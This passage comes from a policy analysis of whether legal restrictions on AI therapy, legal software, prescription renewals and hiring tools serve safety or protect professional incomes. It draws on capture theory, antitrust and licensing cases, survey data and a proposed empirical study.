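*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues, 2022) studied the first results and found no substantial number of consumer complaints in either state. Ricca, who had also worked on the 2014 enforcement study, was not a neutral observer, having earlier run Utah's sandbox office. Few complaints could mean that the services were good, or that customers did not recognise bad ones. Lawyers' clients may also fail to recognise bad work, so a fair comparison would have independent lawyers review a random sample of work from the services and from lawyers, without knowing who had done it.

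The results also provide only limited evidence about AI, because many early participants were firms that employed lawyers and had changed only who owned or financed them. Utah's court has since narrowed the sandbox to focus on people who lack legal help. A traffic-appeal service would be a good candidate for such a programme, because the outcome of each appeal is easy to record and a mistake usually does little harm.

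## Tests that separate safety rules from income protection

A restriction on AI can protect both clients and a profession's income. When the most dangerous professions are also the best organised, it is hard to tell which purpose mattered more, because hazard and lobbying would lead to the same labels.

### Why most labels fit both explanations

The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for four uses of AI. The first number is the hazard, and the second is the political strength of the profession that does the same work.

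| | Strong profession | Weak or no profession |
|---|---|---|
| High hazard | Setting chemotherapy doses (9, 9): both explanations predict a restriction | Identifying wild mushrooms (8, 1): only hazard predicts a restriction |
| Low hazard | Appealing parking tickets (2, 8): only lobbying predicts a restriction | Recommending films (1, 1): neither predicts a restriction |

A strict rule on chemotherapy software would fit both the safety explanation and the income-protection explanation. Only mushroom identification and parking-ticket appeals can help distinguish the two, because their scores for potential harm and for threat to professional income differ.

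Suppose a legislature considers 100 AI uses. Forty are high-hazard uses in fields with a strong profession, like chemotherapy, and 40 are low-hazard uses in fields without one, like film recommendations. Another 10 are high-hazard but involve no strong profession, like identifying mushrooms, and the last 10 are low-hazard but do involve one, like appealing parking tickets. The legislature ignores lobbyists and restricts exactly the 50 high-hazard uses. Someone who believed that only professional strength mattered would still predict the right outcome for 80 of the 100.

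The correlation between hazard and strength in this example is 0.6. A researcher would need 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.6, times as many uses to estimate the effect of each as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the researcher would need about 5.3 times as many.

The scores can also influence each other. Carollo and colleagues showed that an association gains most from licensing where clients fear harm, so dangerous work may make a profession better organised. If radiologists supply most of the evidence about unsupervised software, their views will affect the software's hazard score.

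### What it takes to prove capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger claim than saying that a profession benefited from a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone who alleges it should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the group's interest;
- show that the group deliberately worked for this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

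They were responding partly to Stigler, who wrote that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. The economist Roger Noll had objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. Even a perfectly designed safety rule for AI therapy would bring some clients back to human therapists.

A motive isn't enough to prove capture either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the first federal railway commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it was only an interested observer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission did.

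The Illinois therapy law would be hard to judge by this standard. A critic could define the public interest as reducing the total harm from untreated and badly treated mental illness. The critic would then have to show that the law leaves people worse off than a rule allowing tested and monitored chatbots, but nobody has measured this. The social workers' association did publicly support the bill, but its support may not have changed the text. Engstrom (2013) argues that capture claims in general depend on a difficult judgement about what policy would have looked like if it had served the public.

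The standard may be too strict to be very useful. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case could meet it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's best American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now-abolished agency that controlled entry into the airline industry, but they say proof of the airlines' role "remains elusive". They accept that their standard may miss real cases, but think people claim capture too readily far more often than they overlook it. An article in ProMarket suggests a clear, widely accepted index of capture, but says regulators lack both the measures and enough qualified people to apply them without bias. A failure to prove capture therefore doesn't show that a rule was written for safety.

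Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture, which call for different remedies. Suppose a law on AI therapy prevents 100 serious harms a year, but a clause that therapists asked for causes 30 by keeping people from getting help. If the other conditions were met, this would be weak capture, because the law would still do more good than harm. Legislators could remove the clause and keep the rest. If the clause caused 130 harms, capture would be strong, and the public would be better off without the law.

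The standard applies to companies as well as professions. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens rules that serve the public. Technology companies that seek exemptions for their main products in chatbot laws would meet the standard if they got those exemptions and the public was worse off for it.

### Six practical tests

Legislators usually have to vote on a bill long before anyone could prove capture, but they can check whether a rule's design fits its stated purpose. Each of the following tests can give the wrong answer.

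*Is the rule about a harm or about a type of provider?* A legislature could ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm, no matter who makes them. A law that lets only licensed therapists provide therapy excludes safe chatbots along with dangerous ones. But legislators cannot list every way a conversation might cause harm, and as Yandle noted, simple rules are easier to enforce.

*Does the rule bind professionals who use the same tool?* A system that gives dangerous answers is dangerous in a clinic as well as in a start-up's app. An exemption for professionals is reasonable if they catch most of the mistakes, which a trial could measure. The lack of an exemption doesn't rule out a financial motive, because a rule that limits how much therapists can use AI also protects them from competition with each other.

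*Did anyone compare AI with the human baseline?* Often nobody has collected figures for professionals or for people who get no help, and a regulator may have to act without them. Advocates can also choose the comparison that suits them. A company will prefer to compare its product with no treatment, while a profession will prefer a comparison with a good practitioner who has plenty of time.

One test is whether a lighter rule would be enough. The OECD note on licensing describes several alternatives. A state could license only the manager who supervises the work, or certify good providers and let clients choose. It could also use "negative licensing", under which anyone may practise until the authorities exclude them, for example because they have harmed someone. The note also quotes questions from Australia's Productivity Commission, including whether poor work results from a lack of training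 or from poor incentives. If a company makes its chatbot agree with users because it earns more when they stay longer, a rule about incentives might help more than requiring a therapist to sign off. The weakness of this test is that a lighter rule may fail, and people could get hurt before anyone notices.

One test is whether evidence can lift the restriction. Utah reduces doctors' checks as results come in, whereas Illinois law gives an AI therapist no way to qualify. But an evidence threshold can be so high that it works like a ban. To show with 95% confidence that serious harm occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 cases without a single serious harm. That standard may be sensible for anaesthesia but would be excessive for parking tickets.

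Complaints from injured clients are better evidence of danger than competitors' complaints about low prices, though competitors may see failures that clients miss. It also helps to check whether the regulator acted before receiving any report of harm. If so, it must have had some other reason, which could have been reasonable precaution.

Some of these results are much more informative than others, so counting how many tests a rule fails would be misleading. Suppose, using invented figures, that legislators who want to protect incomes would require a licence 80% of the time, while legislators who care only about safety would do so 60% of the time because licences are easy to check. If the two motives were equally likely to begin with, a licence requirement raises the chance of income protection to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Suppose also that a regulator would act on competitors' complaints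 about prices before anyone reports an injury in 40% of income-protection cases but only 5% of safety cases. Again starting from equal odds, seeing this happen raises the chance to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. The tests also overlap, since a rule that only licensed people can satisfy will rarely allow for evidence about software.

### Tooth whitening in North Carolina

An American antitrust case shows that the source and timing of complaints can reveal whether a rule protects safety or income. Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 salons and shopping-centre kiosks were offering the service for less. Six of the state dental board's eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses and their suppliers to stop. It also wrote to shopping-centre operators, some of whom cancelled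 leases.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) records that few of the dentists' complaints warned of harm to customers and most were mainly about the low prices. Eight of the ten board members during the period had earned substantial fees from teeth whitening. The board's consumer member and its dental hygienist took no part in the investigation.

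The FTC had earlier ruled against the board. Writing for the agency in *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, Rosch noted that the board sent its first letter in January 2006 but did not receive its first complaint of an injury until February 2008. The board could point to only four reports of injury, two of them unsupported by any investigation or medical records. Its members described possible risks but could cite no clinical evidence for them.

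The dentists had an arguable legal point, since state law defined removing stains from teeth as dentistry. But the board had no power to order anyone to stop. It could only have gone to court or referred the matter to a prosecutor, and then someone outside the profession would have examined its claims.

Rosch explained that American antitrust law doesn't accept public safety or good faith as a defence when competitors join to exclude a rival. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board shared the state's immunity from that law. By six votes to three, it held that a board controlled by practising members of the profession has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market.

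The justices were concerned that people who earn money in a market may confuse their own interests with the state's goals. They said they were not questioning the good faith of the board's members. A dentist could sincerely believe that teeth whitening by non-dentists was unsafe and still be a poor judge of the question.

The teeth-whitening case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than any of the AI disputes. The public has an interest in cheap and safe whitening, the board drove out the cheaper providers, and the dentists on the board directed the campaign themselves. Economists for both sides agreed that prices rose, but neither side measured the increase.

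The North Carolina Medical Society complained that the ruling dealt narrowly with antitrust law and neglected the more important issue of protecting the public. In response to the ruling, Merritt, then an officer of the North Carolina State Bar, advised regulators of lawyers to stay within their authority, make careful rules, keep a record that justifies their actions, and be prepared to sue.

That advice matters for legal AI because a committee of practising lawyers, unsupervised by the state, could face the same antitrust problem as the dentists if it ordered an American chatbot company to close. But the ruling doesn't limit legislatures. North Carolina could pass a law reserving tooth whitening for dentists, and antitrust law gives no grounds for challenging the therapy ban that Illinois legislators passed.

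### Caskets, hair braiding and the EU's proportionality test

When a legislature itself restricts competition, American courts usually ask only whether the law is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. They have disagreed about whether protecting an industry's income is a legitimate purpose on its own. Several of the cases concerned laws that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets.

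In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (Boggs, 2002), a federal appeals court struck down Tennessee's law. The court held that protecting "a discrete interest group from economic competition" is not a legitimate purpose, according to *Sixth Circuit Decision Puts Another Nail in Coffin Of State-Imposed Casket Monopolies* by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented the sellers. In 2013 another appeals court reached a similar result in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille*, a case brought by Louisiana monks who made wooden caskets. Louisiana didn't require a casket for burial and set no standards for building one, so a funeral director's licence did little to protect buyers from a bad casket.

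A third appeals court upheld Oklahoma's law, which required casket sellers to have a room for embalming and an area for viewing bodies. An online shop needs neither. Reason's *Coffin Break* (2005) reports that the court ruled in *Powers v. Harris* (2004) that "intrastate economic protectionism constitutes a legitimate state interest", and that the judges did not pretend the rules made sense as consumer protection. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Casket Protectionism* (2018) explains that the court's version of the test required the sellers to prove that the law was absurd.

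A judge who followed *Powers* could uphold a ban on AI legal advice without deciding whether it made anyone safer, but one who followed *Craigmiles* would need a plausible safety reason. Such a reason is hard to find for caskets but easy to find for legal advice or therapy, so these cases help identify only the most extreme laws. A rule can survive in court even if the evidence for it is weak, as with South Carolina's law on online eye tests.

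Legislators can look for a better rule, which a court applying this test usually can't. Klein (2022), in *Occupational Licensing*, describes the case of Ndioba Niang, who braided hair in Missouri without using chemicals or heat. The state required her to complete at least 1,000 hours of training, at an average cost of over $10,000, in courses that didn't cover her kind of braiding. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement, although it called the fit between the rule and its purpose "imperfect". In 2018 Missouri replaced it with a $20 fee, a training video of four to six hours and inspections. A much lighter rule was therefore available, though showing that it protects customers equally well would require data on infections and injuries.

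Under a 2018 directive, European Union member states that want to restrict access to a profession must first look for lighter rules and show that the restriction serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. According to the OECD note, purely economic reasons do not count. Member states must also consider whether the work is complex enough to justify the qualification, whether other professions could share it, and how the new rule would combine with existing ones.

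These questions are close to the practical tests, and a member state that wanted to reserve AI therapy for licensed therapists would probably have to answer them. The directive applies to national rules on professions, so it doesn't cover the AI Act. It also relies on governments to assess their own proposals, and some of the justifications they give are very general. The OECD note quotes one claim that an academic qualification guarantees the necessary knowledge and skills, and points out that the claim doesn't explain how.

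### Applying the tests to four cases

The table applies the six tests to Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the Utah medical board's request to suspend AI prescription renewals, the Israeli bar's threat against the traffic-fine service LoFrayer, and the EU's listing of hiring software as high risk.

| Test | Therapy ban | Opposition to AI renewals | Action against legal software | EU entry on hiring |
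|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a harm or a provider? | Provider | Both: specific harms, and review by a clinician | Provider | Harm, mainly discrimination and lost work |
| Binds professionals using the same tool? | Yes, strictly | Not addressed | No, lawyers may use AI | Yes, any employer |
| Compares AI with the human baseline? | No | No, although the state partly did | No | No |
| Would a lighter rule do? | Probably: trials, monitoring and crisis procedures | Possibly: the pilot already has staged checks | Probably: proof of accuracy, insurance or a supervised trial | It is already fairly light |
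| Can evidence lift it? | Only through a new law | Unclear | Not under the current rule | Yes, the Commission can remove entries |
| Who complained? | Families, psychologists and social workers | Doctors, then a consumer group | A lawyer in the same field | Mostly people and groups concerned about discrimination |

The hiring entry is a useful comparison because no licensed profession competes with hiring software. The Commission still neglected to compare the software with human performance, so the same omission in Illinois is weak evidence that therapists' incomes influenced the law.

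LoFrayer's case looks most like the dentists' case. A competitor complained, the bar association cited no injured driver, and a bad appeal of an ordinary ticket would probably do little harm. But the association was relying on an existing law that reserves legal advice for lawyers, and it would have needed a judge's approval to force the site to close, a step the dental board bypassed.

The therapy ban gives mixed results. The harm that families had described mostly involved chatbots that the ban may not cover. The strict limits on therapists' own use of AI are hard to explain as protection for the whole profession, since many therapists might want to use it. Giving tested products no way to qualify fits a safety purpose least well, but a hurried legislature could have left out such a provision without any request from therapists.

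The doctors in Utah had a stronger safety argument than the bar association, because a wrongly renewed prescription can cause serious injury and the pilot started with little independent evidence. Their reaction to future evidence will be more informative than their original letter. If the state's independent review finds that the AI makes fewer dangerous mistakes than doctors, and the board still insists that a doctor approve every renewal, its position will be harder to attribute to safety alone.

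### Public dislike of AI

Voters may want to restrict AI even when no profession asks for it and the measured hazard is low. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable if their health-care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In surveys at the same time, 79% said they would not want to use an AI chatbot for mental health support, and 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. Public dislike could help explain both the therapy bans and the high-risk label on hiring software, even though only therapy is a licensed profession.

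Some of this dislike persists when AI performs better than people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, found that patients worried AI would overlook what was unique about them. Their resistance disappeared when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it.

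That last finding makes professional influence harder to identify. Patients apparently prefer assistive AI, as Fooken and colleagues' model predicts providers will, so a legislature that required a doctor's approval might be following doctors, patients or both.

Another test is whether a rule requires the human reviewer to hold a professional licence. People who simply dislike decisions by machines should be satisfied with a competent human who can overrule the software, as in the EU's and Colorado's rules, while a profession that wants to protect its income needs that reviewer to be licensed. This test is imperfect too, because many people trust a licence and may want a licensed reviewer for that reason.

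Survey answers are also a poor guide to behaviour. Most people told Pew that they wouldn't want a chatbot's support, yet Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that Americans seek it millions of times a year. Opinions may have changed since 2022, or people may turn to chatbots when they have no better option.

It is debatable whether dislike of AI justifies a restriction. Someone who wants a human therapist can choose one if companies disclose that their product is AI, so a ban mainly affects people who would have chosen the chatbot. A job applicant usually can't choose how an employer reads applications, so dislike of AI is a stronger argument for restricting it in hiring than in therapy.

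### A study that could separate the explanations

American states offer the best chance to compare these explanations, because the same chatbot is available in all of them. Its error rate is much the same in Ohio as in Illinois, so how dangerous the software is can't explain why Illinois banned AI therapy and Ohio didn't. Local conditions still differ, and a ban does more damage where therapists are scarce. If legislators cared about total harm, bans should be less common in those states.

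Researchers could start by coding each clause of every relevant bill, including bills that failed. They would record whether a clause requires a licensed person or just a competent one, and whether evidence can lift the restriction. They could then estimate

L = a·H + b·P + c·D + controls

where L is whether the bill requires a licensed person, H is harm that people in the state had reported before the bill, P is the strength of the professional association, and D is public dislike of AI. The controls would include the supply of professionals, the party in power and the year. The hazard explanation predicts that *a* will be positive, the lobbying explanation predicts the same for *b*, and public dislike should show up in *c*.

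Researchers should measure a professional association's strength before chatbots became common, since a dispute over AI could attract members and donations. Campaign spending is the obvious measure, but access to decision-makers may also matter. Fooken and colleagues cite research showing that medical specialties with closer ties to the committee that advises Medicare on fees obtain higher prices.

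States with strong professional associations may simply regulate everything more heavily. To allow for this, researchers could compare licensed work with similar unlicensed work in the same states. Suppose 40% of states with strong therapists' associations require a licensed person for AI therapy, against 10% of states with weak ones. Suppose also that 15% of the first group and 10% of the second require a licensed person for AI life coaching, a field that generally needs no licence. The difference is 30 points for therapy and 5 for coaching, which leaves 25 points that general strictness doesn't explain. The comparison would work only if the two uses were about equally hazardous.

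Counting only bans would give the study too few cases. If seven states have bans and researchers divide the 50 states into two equal groups by the strength of their professional associations, chance alone would produce a split of five to two or wider about 42% of the time, and six to one or wider about 10% of the time. The study therefore also needs to include individual clauses and failed bills.

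Drafts and amendments could provide the evidence of causation that Carpenter and Moss want. Researchers should also look for requests that legislators refused, because counting only an association's successes would exaggerate its influence.

A second part of the study would measure whether the public gained or lost. Researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm and the number of people who get any treatment, both before and after a ban and between neighbouring counties on either side of the state line. The effect could be hard to detect, since people in Illinois can still talk to a general chatbot. If most did, the ban would protect few people from bad advice and bring therapists few new clients.
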